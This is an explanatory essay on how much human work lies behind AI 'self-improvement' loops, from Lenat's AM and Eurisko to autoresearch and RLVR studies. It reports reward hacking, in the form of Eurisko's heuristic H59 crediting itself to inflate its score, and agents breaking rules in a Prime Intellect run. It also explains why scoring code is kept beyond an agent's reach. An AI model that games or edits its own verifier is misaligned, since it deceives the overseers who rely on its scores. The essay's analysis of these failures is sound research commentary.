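# Human contributions to AI systems that are said to improve themselves

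## What a self-improvement loop is and where people enter it

A self-improvement loop is a process in which an AI system proposes changes to itself or to its training, tests them, keeps some and continues from the result. The idea predates any working example. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote two programs, AM and Eurisko, that built new concepts out of old ones. Eurisko could also rewrite its own rules of thumb. Most of today's loops are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on an enormous amount of it, which lets it write prose, answers and computer code, including the code that trains other models.

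Every such loop also contains a good deal of human work. A designer builds the loop before it runs. An operator, often the same person, launches, watches, repairs or steers it. A human input is anything a person supplied that affected the result. Lenat divided the credit for Eurisko's victory in a wargame tournament by percentage, giving himself about 60 percent and the program 40. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, argues that such percentages have no stable meaning until someone names the quantity being measured, such as time spent or amount of text, and that one party's contribution may depend on the other's. So it makes sense to list the inputs before trying to weigh them.

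### One loop through two rounds

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who by then worked independently, began a project called autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, see the results and continue. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may edit only one file, which holds the training code. Each training run lasts five minutes, and the agent must not change this limit, the data or the scoring code. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text set aside for scoring, so lower is better.

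A small public project, *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026), logged some real rounds. The untouched file scored 1.1186, and lower scores are better. In the first round, the agent proposed a higher learning rate, so that training moves the model further at each step. It ran the altered file for five minutes and got 1.0776, so the change was kept and the altered file became the new starting point. In the second round, the agent proposed a deeper model, with more layers. This scored 1.1471, worse than the untouched file, so the change was discarded and the agent continued from the round-one file. It then tried processing less text at each step and got 1.0591.

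The deeper model was probably rejected because it needs more computing for each step and so fits fewer steps into five minutes. Given an hour, it might have been accepted. Whoever set the time limit came close to telling the agent to prefer shallow models and many small steps. Not all of the findings are due to the time limit, though. Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that in Karpathy's own two-day run the agent tried 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, and that the same 20 sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. Kahn also pointed out that the agent was tuning a separate, much smaller model than the one it ran on. The agent itself was therefore no better after 700 experiments than when it started, so "self-improvement" describes the case only loosely.

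### Four things a loop can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort loops by whether they change the model itself or the software around it. Two other targets of improvement need separate categories: a program that the loop is searching for, and the research process that builds the next model.

Some loops change a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described as the major new stage of training to emerge in 2025. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the question is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes a batch of answers, and a short program extracts the final number from each and compares it with 77. A match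 scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Training then shifts the weights so that answers like the successful ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats over many questions, sometimes returning to the same ones hundreds of times. For computer code, the checking program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. No person grades the answers during training, but a person had to supply the question, the correct answer and the rule for finding the final number in the model's response. The model also has to get some answers right at the start, because a batch of zeros contains no successful answers to reinforce. That fits Lambert's account that the method became workable for reasoning only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

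Other loops keep the model's weights fixed and change its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe four stages: diagnose failures, propose edits, validate them, and deploy what passes. The Chinese company MiniMax gives an example in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Its M2.7 model spent 100 rounds revising an internal programming harness and raised the score on the company's own tests by 30 percent. One addition detects when an agent is repeating itself. Shah and Kathrotia list three choices that shape any such loop: which model proposes the edits, which code it may edit, and where the scoring program is stored. The designer makes all three choices. Shah and Kathrotia insist that the scoring program be kept in read-only storage, because an agent that can edit it can pass without doing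 the work.

A loop can also search for a program that is useful in its own right. The best-known case is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found a faster way to multiply matrices. In such loops, a better program is easily mistaken for a better searcher. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates the two with a toy experiment in which a repair procedure altered small logic circuits until they matched a target, and an exact checker confirmed each success. In the largest setting, trying candidates in a fixed order took 1,094 checks on average, while using each failure to rule out further candidates took about 10, but both procedures could reach the same 2,187 targets. The number of reachable targets had grown from 81 to 2,187 because Lu let the procedure edit more parts of the circuit. Lu also proved that no search strategy could have reached certain targets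 under the narrower permission. The experiment shows that a score can rise because someone widened the permissions, but it involves no learning, so it offers no estimate of how often this happens in practice.

Finally, a loop can take over part of the research that produces the next model. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon describe agents that reworked the training data and settings of NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model over several weeks. The result scored 0.86 on a public contest leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87. Autoresearch does the same kind of work on a small scale, though it fits more than one category because it edits a program that trains a model. Any of these loops would be recursive if improvements from one cycle added to the capacity for the next, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as the defining feature.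 The paper also calls for anyone claiming autonomous improvement to specify how much humans were involved and where.

### Six places where people enter

Before the run, people supply four things: a starting model, problems and seeds, a verifier, and an environment.

The starting model is the trained model a loop begins from. Autoresearch uses two models, the small one being trained and a far more capable one that proposes the edits, drawing on whatever it has learned from published work on machine learning. A seed is an example, task or solution that the loop receives at the start. (A random seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness.) Karpathy's seed was a 630-line script that already trained a model competently. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the seed was only a stub that declined to answer. The agent turned it into a program for aligning recorded Quran recitations with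 the text, which did about ten times better than a pipeline that engineers had refined for months. People had still chosen the problem and the measure of success.

The verifier is the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as correct or better; for autoresearch it is the function that computes bits per byte. An environment is the whole setting in which an agent is trained or tested, including its tasks, tools, simulated workplace and scoring. Much of the designer's work on an environment can go unnoticed. Shi and colleagues explain that people settled in advance everything that had to be right for a run to execute, from data formats to the configuration of the computing cluster, so that the agents could spend their effort on meaningful changes. People had also done their own round of proposing, testing and discarding when they tried an earlier design, in which specialised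 agents passed work to one another, and dropped it after it failed.

During the run, operators make repairs. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published by the company Prime Intellect in May 2026, describes two coding agents competing to train a small model in as few steps as possible. Over two weeks and some 10,000 training runs, they brought the record down to 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The operators stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or correct it when it broke the rules or fixated on one method. Early on, they explained that the goal was to keep beating each new record, which the company says mattered a lot. The run also shows that what people contribute before a run and during it can be hard to separate. Other people were publicly posting new methods while the agents worked, and one agent picked up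 an important one, Contra-Muon, only because an operator had restarted it and it looked again at what was new.

People decide which runs, random seeds and outputs to report, and often when to stop the loop. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes its loop as "fully autonomous", but whenever the agent paused, a script prompted it to continue until the user judged that it had done enough, typically after 50 to 200 iterations. Selecting changes by their scores also affects what the final score means. A selection set contains the items used to decide which change to keep, and a held-out set contains items not used in any such decision. Shi and colleagues call their 0.86 a held-out score, but an agent fetched the leaderboard after every round and the results guided the search, so the figure is strictly a selection score. People still audit the outcome in nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen, Wang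 and Qu surveyed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026).

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

The word can mean that nobody acted during the run, that nobody supplied knowledge specific to the task, or that nobody set the goal. The Amazon system is a clear example of a loop that fits the first meaning but not the other two.

Shi and colleagues report no human intervention between the preparation of the starting workspace and the final submission. But the workspace already held a base model, a data pipeline, and training and evaluation code that people had checked, and it scored 0.80 on the leaderboard before any agent changed it. The four rounds then raised the score to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86.

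People also wrote what Shi and colleagues call a constitution, standing rules that the agent in charge of the search could read but not change. In the third round, the internal development score rose from 0.84 to 0.93 while the leaderboard score barely moved. For the fourth round, the agent stopped asking for a higher internal score, which fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard score edged up again. Shi and colleagues prize this result most and present it as discovery, arguing that the system changed what counted as evidence. But the principle the agents applied was in the constitution from the start. It ranked the leaderboard above the internal score, directed the agent to treat the gap between the two as a signal, and called for a change of approach when the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. The agents still did the real work of finding out which puzzles were misleading them and what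 to do about it.

As for the goal, NVIDIA set the puzzles and the contest, and people at Amazon chose to enter it.

Published scales of autonomy mostly track the first and last of these claims. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, separates the top two levels of its scale by whether the AI forms its own objectives. The team rated its own research tasks from level 2 to level 4 out of 5. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a closed loop that works within a predefined question is level 3 out of 5. These ratings don't show how much task knowledge people had built in beforehand.

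The wording of a claim often shows what it covers. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) claims only that no human intervened "during search", and says openly that it started from public recipes. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves itself "given only a task specification and a verifier", which are two of the six inputs. Even the claim that no human intervened during search needs checking, because Prime Intellect used "autonomous" for a project with about 100 interventions.

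### A checklist for any report of self-improvement

| Where people enter | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (before) | Which model proposes the changes, which model do they alter, and what could each do before the first round? | Scores for the unaltered model on the same test |
| Problems and seeds (before) | Who wrote the tasks and the first solution, and how good was that solution? | The seed's own score, and ideally a second run from a worse seed |
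| Verifier (before) | Who decided what counts as better, and can the system reach the code that decides? | Scoring code outside the agent's control, with an account of wrong answers it let through |
| Environment (before) | What did people fix, forbid or solve in advance so that the runs would work? | A list of locked files, time limits and permitted tools, and of earlier designs that failed |
| Repairs (during) | What did operators do between launch and the last result, and how often? | A dated log of restarts, corrections and clarified instructions |
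| Selection (after) | How many runs, random seeds and outputs did people choose among, and who decided when to stop? | Results for every run, and a score on items that nobody used for choosing |

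## AM and Eurisko: what Lenat did and what his programs did

Douglas Lenat wrote more about his own part in a self-improvement loop than most people who have built one. People typed in everything that AM and Eurisko contained at the start, so the human inputs are easier to list than in a loop that starts from a language model. It has not proved much easier to judge how much those inputs contributed to the results.

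### How AM got from sets to numbers

Lenat earned his doctorate at Stanford University in 1976 with AM, short for Automated Mathematician. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory (the study of collections of things) and several hundred heuristics (rules of thumb) about how to do mathematics. He then planned to leave it alone and see what it did.

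AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots for properties such as its definition, known examples and worth, a number rating how promising it was. An agenda listed tasks, such as finding examples of a particular concept, and ranked them by the reasons for doing them. AM took the top task, collected the heuristics that might help with it and ran them. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a concept or add tasks to the agenda. AM then moved on to the next task.

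AM's route to arithmetic began with a test, supplied by Lenat, for whether two lists are equal. AM loosened it into a test for whether they are the same length. A heuristic named CANONIZE then searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would be equal, and found that replacing every element with the symbol T worked. A list of three things becomes T, T, T, which can represent the number three. AM then reached addition, multiplication, divisors, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

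AM labelled its new concept Bags-of-Ts, and Lenat renamed it Numbers. Haase, who had partly rebuilt both of Lenat's programs at MIT, found in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the heuristic CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of patterns fixed in advance, and that AM used it just once, in the step that led to this concept. Because its only use came at the most important moment of the run, CANONIZE is hard to tell apart from a hint, even if Lenat never meant it as one.

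After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to numbers, and that the program needed to produce new ones. AM could not do this because each heuristic was a piece of Lisp code that it could neither inspect nor change. In Eurisko, which Lenat began in 1976, each heuristic was a frame like any other concept, with slots for its conditions, actions, track record and worth. Heuristics that could alter concepts could therefore alter heuristics too.

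### A heuristic applied to itself

One of them, H13, was to try making more specialised versions of any operation that was only occasionally useful. H13 was only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied H13 to H13 itself. Lenat reported in 1982 that two of the 298 resulting variants were potentially more useful than the original. Four were the original in a different form, 180 did the same thing in fewer situations, 107 were so narrow that they would practically never apply, and five were harmful.

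Lenat then restarted the program with four of its own new heuristics in place, those it had given the highest worth. This run produced 39 variants, two of them potentially useful, and took 75 tasks and 9 minutes of processor time, compared with 500 tasks and 34 minutes in the earlier run.

Rules that the program had written made its next run almost four times as fast, which looks like self-improvement in the full sense. But that run repeated the case that the rules had come from, so it can't show that they would help anywhere else. The number of useful variants didn't rise, and four harmful ones still got through. Lenat could stop those only by adding rules by hand.

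### The 1981 fleet

Trillion Credit Squadron is a contest in designing space fleets for the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on up to 100 ships, choosing about 50 features for each, under more than 100 pages of rules. Over the July 4 weekend of 1981, Lenat entered Eurisko's fleet in a six-round knockout tournament in San Mateo, California, and won. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before. *EURISKO*, Lenat's main paper on the program, published in 1983, gives enough detail to separate his work from the program's.

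| Stage | What Lenat did | What Eurisko did |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Chose a game that turns on fleet design more than tactics, and selected the topic "Games" with a cursor | Used a general heuristic to put fleet battles on its agenda |
| Knowledge | Entered 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, damage and the rules of battle | Generated over 100 routine tasks from them |
| Simulation | Added three heuristics for deciding when a battle was over and who would win | Fought the battles, at 2 to 30 minutes each |
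| Seed | Supplied a fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun | Altered it, at random to begin with |
| Learning | Went through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting some heuristics and rewarding others | Compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules |
| Tournament | Commanded the fleet and talked the last opponent into surrender | Nothing |

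Lenat said that all the designs were Eurisko's. Fleets with smaller, more numerous and more heavily armoured ships kept winning the simulated battles, and large numbers of small missile weapons replaced the huge guns. From such results the program derived the general rule that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post that reproduces the fleet list, shows that the 75 ships of the main battle line were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap under the rules.

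Eurisko's oddest ships came from an accident. One otherwise awful fleet included a tiny, very agile, purely defensive ship that nothing could hit, so the fleet could never quite lose. Eurisko turned this into a design rule. Another rule then made the program search for a ship that could destroy such a ship, and it eventually found a slow, unarmoured one with the largest possible guidance computer and a single enormous weapon. This design was useless against almost anything else.

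Lenat also described a loophole in the casualty rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, leaving enough after the first hit. But no ship in the 1981 list has a crew of 101, so this trick may belong to a later fleet or to a design that never went to San Mateo.

Lenat's starting fleet is evidence that the program contributed to the winning design. The game's designers had modelled the problem mathematically and concluded from computer runs that about twenty giant ships made the best fleet. Most entrants brought similar fleets. Lenat's starting fleet followed the same conventional approach, which led in a different direction from the design that won.

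The runner-up's fleet is evidence against this. Lenat wrote that it was similar to his, "though not so extreme", with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. If another entrant could arrive at that design, the central idea did not depend on Eurisko. Only Lenat's fleet had the specialist ships, and they never fired in the final. Lenat himself pointed out to his opponent that if he were losing, he could leave only the unhittable ship, which Eurisko had found, in the line, withdraw the others for repair and in effect restart the battle as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and gave up.

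Lenat also wrote that the win made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States. According to Hobby Pages, there were three separate Trillion Credit Squadron competitions that year, with different winners and no play-off.

### What the 60/40 estimate could measure

Of Lenat's contributions, his culling of heuristics is the hardest to assess. He let the program run overnight and in the morning removed heuristics he thought "invalid or undesirable" and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He put the total computing time at 1,300 hours, which makes over 100 inspections if he did one every 12 hours. The total may include work on the second fleet, because an account he published in 1982 gave roughly 500 hours. Lenat was therefore part of the verifier throughout, and his taste was one of its criteria.

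Lenat gave his 60/40 estimate immediately after describing this, and added that "neither party could have won alone". He offered no calculation.

Lenat's division of credit, 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to the program, is hard to match to any measure of what each contributed. He credited the program with all the innovative designs and design rules, so a count of ideas would give it far more than 40 percent. A count of what each party knew about the game at the start would give it nothing, because Lenat had typed in all 146 concepts, each about half a page long. Machine time can't be the basis either, since the split was already 60/40 when he put the computing at 500 hours. If neither could have won alone, a Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order of joining, would divide the credit equally.

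Judging by its place in the paper, the best guess is that the figure expresses how much Lenat thought the culling mattered. His description leaves it unclear how much it did. He said he recognised the importance of some discoveries that the program had undervalued, which suggests that the culling changed the result. He also said he caught errors that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time before being corrected by Eurisko", which suggests that it mostly saved time. A second run without the culling (an ablation) could have settled this, but Lenat reported none.

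The closest thing to a control in the paper comes from a different domain, a simulation of evolving animals. The simulated species hardly progressed when mutations were random, but it progressed quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. This supports the claim that the heuristics contributed to the progress. However, Lenat gave no numbers, and the comparison doesn't show how the fleet heuristics would have performed without a person removing the bad ones.

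### The second win

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. One change banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable lifeboat nearly worthless. It is uncertain how much of the change was aimed at Lenat. Hobby Pages inferred from the printed rulebook that the permitted technology level was due to rise each year anyway, and petedavies, a player who has collected the surviving sources, wrote that accounts differ on whether any special tournament rules applied.

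Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the event, which would have been too little time to find a winning fleet in the first year. Many of the old designs were now illegal, but most of the general heuristics still held, and the rule about near-extremes quickly led to a ship with practically no defence. The fleet Lenat took to Baltimore was mostly very fast ships with no armour, the reverse of the year before, and it won too. He said the organisers then asked him not to come back.

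If that account is right, it is the best evidence that Eurisko accumulated something of lasting use, because what it learned from one problem shortened its search in another. But the account rests almost entirely on Lenat's word. The 1982 fleet list has not surfaced. Somebody also had to encode the new rules, and Lenat left no record of how long that took or how heavily he culled the second time.

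People also contributed to Eurisko's work in other fields. When Lenat had it design three-dimensional computer chips, it at first worked with regions of treated silicon. The Stanford engineer James Gibbons decided that this level was too low, and the team switched to conduction paths. Soon afterwards the program produced a device that computed two logical functions at once. In number theory, it found a valid but slow way of factoring numbers, which Lenat replaced with a fast one.

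### What Eurisko could not safely change

Lenat had also stored the program's control loop in frames so that Eurisko could rewrite the code that picks a topic, a task and a heuristic. In his words, this "has always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to the program's poor grasp of programming. Smaller changes to its own code sometimes helped. Eurisko found that a fast test for equality could occasionally replace a slow one, although most such substitutions were useless or broke something. The program improved its own heuristics and occasionally a line of its code, but the loop that ran them was still the one Lenat wrote.

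The worth numbers also needed protection. An early product, H59, climbed to a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't at first see what was so good about it. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could also have altered any safeguard, so Lenat eventually set aside a small protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify. Shah and Kathrotia's read-only scoring program is much the same remedy.

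### The argument over why AM worked

Eurisko grew out of AM, so doubts about AM also apply to Eurisko. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as their example of a wider fault in the field. They argued that researchers were building large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was not always clear, which gave others no stable base for further work. They thought AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were "somewhat obscure".

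Lenat had drafted a response by October 1982. He agreed with the moral the critics drew but wished they had dissected someone else's program. He conceded that the 243 heuristics he had reported corresponded to about 150 in the code, some of them very big, because he had often described one piece of code as several rules. He maintained that he had described the control structure accurately and that the complications were in the rules.

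The discrepancy affects more than the count, because a reader who can't see inside a large rule can't tell a general principle of discovery from code that happens to lead to prime numbers. For example, Lenat presented CANONIZE as a general operation on any two suitable tests, but Haase found that in practice it handled only a few kinds of list.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown's published reply, appeared in the same volume of the same journal. It shifted the explanation of AM's success from the heuristics to the way AM represented concepts. In AM, a mathematical concept was a short piece of Lisp. The definition of a set of sets, for instance, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so small changes to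 short Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics. Lenat wrote in 1983 that AM was really exploring small Lisp programs, and that seen in that light its success was "much more like a fluke". He credited John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and the logician Alonzo Church, whose work McCarthy drew on.

This human input is easy to overlook because the people who supplied it had no part in AM. It also explains why heuristics were so much harder to improve than mathematical concepts. When Lenat first let heuristics modify one another, the results were terrible, because some heuristics contained more than a page of code and almost any change to a page of code breaks it. Over about six years he and his colleagues, and to some extent Eurisko itself, divided that code among dozens of specialised slots, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to three. After that the same simple changes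 began to produce useful heuristics, so people had largely engineered for Eurisko an advantage that AM had by luck.

Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, an earlier paper on the same rebuilding project, accepted the point about Lisp but thought it only a partial explanation. He argued that an exhaustive search would eventually have found both multiplication and divisors, since multiplication was one small change away from AM's starting concepts and divisors were only five away. He thought AM's real achievement was to define numbers and primes and then use them to look for further concepts. His own program, Cyrano, also started from sets and reached numbers.

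None of this satisfied the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987) pointed out that Lenat had by then explained AM's success and failure in three ways: by its heuristics, by its representation and, most recently, by the need for a vast store of common knowledge. Nobody had tested any of these explanations, and Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" for lack of follow-up studies. That was a little harsh, as Haase had analysed its mechanism and regarded Lenat as unusual in the field for going back to his own program at all. But Haase studied how the parts worked and did not measure how much each contributed.

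Dietterich hypothesized that AM's operations for creating concepts happened to generate a space dense with interesting mathematics, in which case neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had written a set of operations that could be applied by brute force and that led to addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and many more of AM's concepts. Shen's result counts against Lenat's original account, in which the heuristics were the source of power, and also against the idea that AM itself deserves most of the credit. People had supplied the heuristics, the language and the operations, and the dispute was over which of these was responsible for AM's results.

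### The recovered code

For forty years outsiders couldn't settle such questions by running Eurisko, because Lenat kept the code to himself and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched for file names Lenat had mentioned in his thesis. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files turned up in a public archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected them during Lenat's lifetime. Eurisko was there too, along with files related to Traveller.

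In 2024 another user got Eurisko running, with almost no changes, on a revived version of the Lisp system for which Lenat wrote it. seveno4's *EURISKO* explains how to compile, load and start the program, but does not report that it made any discovery or designed any fleet. The state of AM is less certain, because one of the main files in white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* is much newer than the rest and may not match them.

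The recovery confirmed that Eurisko was a real, working program, which some people had doubted. Nobody appears to have repeated its tournament results, with or without a person culling the heuristics.

People on web forums have argued that it was really Lenat who won, with Eurisko as little more than a battle simulator, or that any simple search would have beaten players who had no computer. Either could be true. Lenat said that fleet design mostly decided the battles, and fast simulation helps in that kind of game. But he also thought there were too many possible fleets for systematic or random search, and neither he nor his doubters have published a test. Someone could now run one by loading the 146 concepts and the twenty large ships, leaving the program alone for 1,300 hours, doing the same with a plain random search, and setting the two resulting fleets against the published list from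 1981.

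## The starting model and the human text it learned from

Lenat could list what went into Eurisko, but nobody can do that for a language model, because companies train it on trillions of words that people wrote for their own purposes. When a self-improvement loop then raises the model's score, the loop may have created an ability or drawn out one that the starting model already had but seldom used.

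Researchers can test how much the starting model contributes in three practical ways. They can run the same loop from different starting models, replace the reward with a random or wrong one, or give the starting model hundreds of attempts and see whether it can already do what the trained model does. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics.

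### The same loop from two starting models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called Countdown. The player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

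Since the loop was the same, the gap had to come from the starting models. In its written working, Qwen more often checked results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals, and reasoned backwards from the target. To see whether these habits caused the gap, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama briefly on Countdown solutions in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed them. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Filler text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 percent, so the improvement didn't come from longer text alone.

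They then changed the human text Llama learned from, training it on 8.3 million tokens (word fragments) of mathematical web pages that showed the habits before running the same reinforcement learning. Llama again ended up close to Qwen. An equally large set of pages that lacked the habits helped little. A larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets into the same format, so the rewriting alone can't explain the difference. In this experiment, the starting text determined whether the loop worked well or hardly at all, but two small models and one puzzle are too few to estimate how much it matters in general.

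### Rewarding wrong answers and coin tosses

If the reward contains no information about which answers are correct, the verifier can't have caused any improvement. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, under several reward rules. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems.

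| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| That most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random gave one model almost three-quarters of the gain it got from correct rewards. Most other models showed no similar gain. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards, although OLMo did improve with correct ones.

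Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python. It put code in 65 percent of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. The answers with code were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share with code to over 90 percent. Shao and colleagues got about half of the full gain without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score to 64.4 percent. The same opening cut one Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

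Training with random rewards can favour what a model already tends to write, even though such rewards ought to push it in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of each word, in proportion to that probability. When their probabilities rise, a word with a 1 percent chance soon reaches the limit, while a word with a 90 percent chance practically never does. When they removed clipping, scores rose or fell by chance.

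With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first, then fell back as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. This looks like learning from the verifier, and random rewards did not reproduce it.

### Test problems in the training data

The starting model may also have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's exact completion rate fell to zero. This is contamination, meaning that test problems had got into the training data, probably from web pages that also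 included the solutions.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. On these, correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made it worse. They conclude that spurious rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) also found that random rewards failed on newly generated arithmetic problems.

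The contamination is hard to dispute, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Long sums are a poor test of whether writing a program without running it helps. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by simply recalling stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the random tokens sharply changed the outcome, as it did with Qwen and Llama models. Random rewards can apparently strengthen whatever behaviour a prompt elicits, in more than one family of models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

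The disagreement matters less than it seems for dividing credit, because a memorised answer and an inherited habit both come from the starting model. They differ in how much they help on a new problem.

A loop can also look creative simply because the starting model was scored too low. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in Qwen's official chat format badly lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several papers, including the one on spurious rewards. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat what the starting model scores with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

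### Many attempts by the starting model

A model that fails at its first attempt may succeed at its fiftieth. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has the same chance p of solving a problem at every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 256, this comes to about 0.99. Someone who looks at only one answer will usually conclude that the model can't solve the problem, even though 256 answers would almost always show that it can.

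The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to an average success rate can mislead. If a model solves half the problems in a test in 4 percent of attempts and never solves the other half, its average is also 2 percent, but its pass@256 is only 50 percent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Over 450 training steps, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. Given enough attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the starting model could solve 23, including all 19 that another trained version could solve.

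Lucky guesses could account for some of this, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the starting model's rare successes on that contest, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it can already produce, but loses some of the rare ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k throughout.

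DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go with no human examples and kept improving. But a language model searches a vastly larger space, and would hardly ever earn a reward if training on human text had not made sensible answers more likely. That training also keeps the model close to what the text contains.

Training that raises the score from 10 percent to 28 still greatly benefits a person who asks once and can't check the answer. But the comparison suggests that the model had most of the ability before the loop began.

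### Whether more training adds abilities

Researchers who favour prolonged reinforcement learning reply that such runs are too short. They argue that a model trained for much longer, on more varied tasks, can reach solutions its starting model never produces. Yue and colleagues left that possibility open. Their longer runs had lower pass@256 than their shorter ones, but 450 steps on competition mathematics is a weak test of the argument for longer training.

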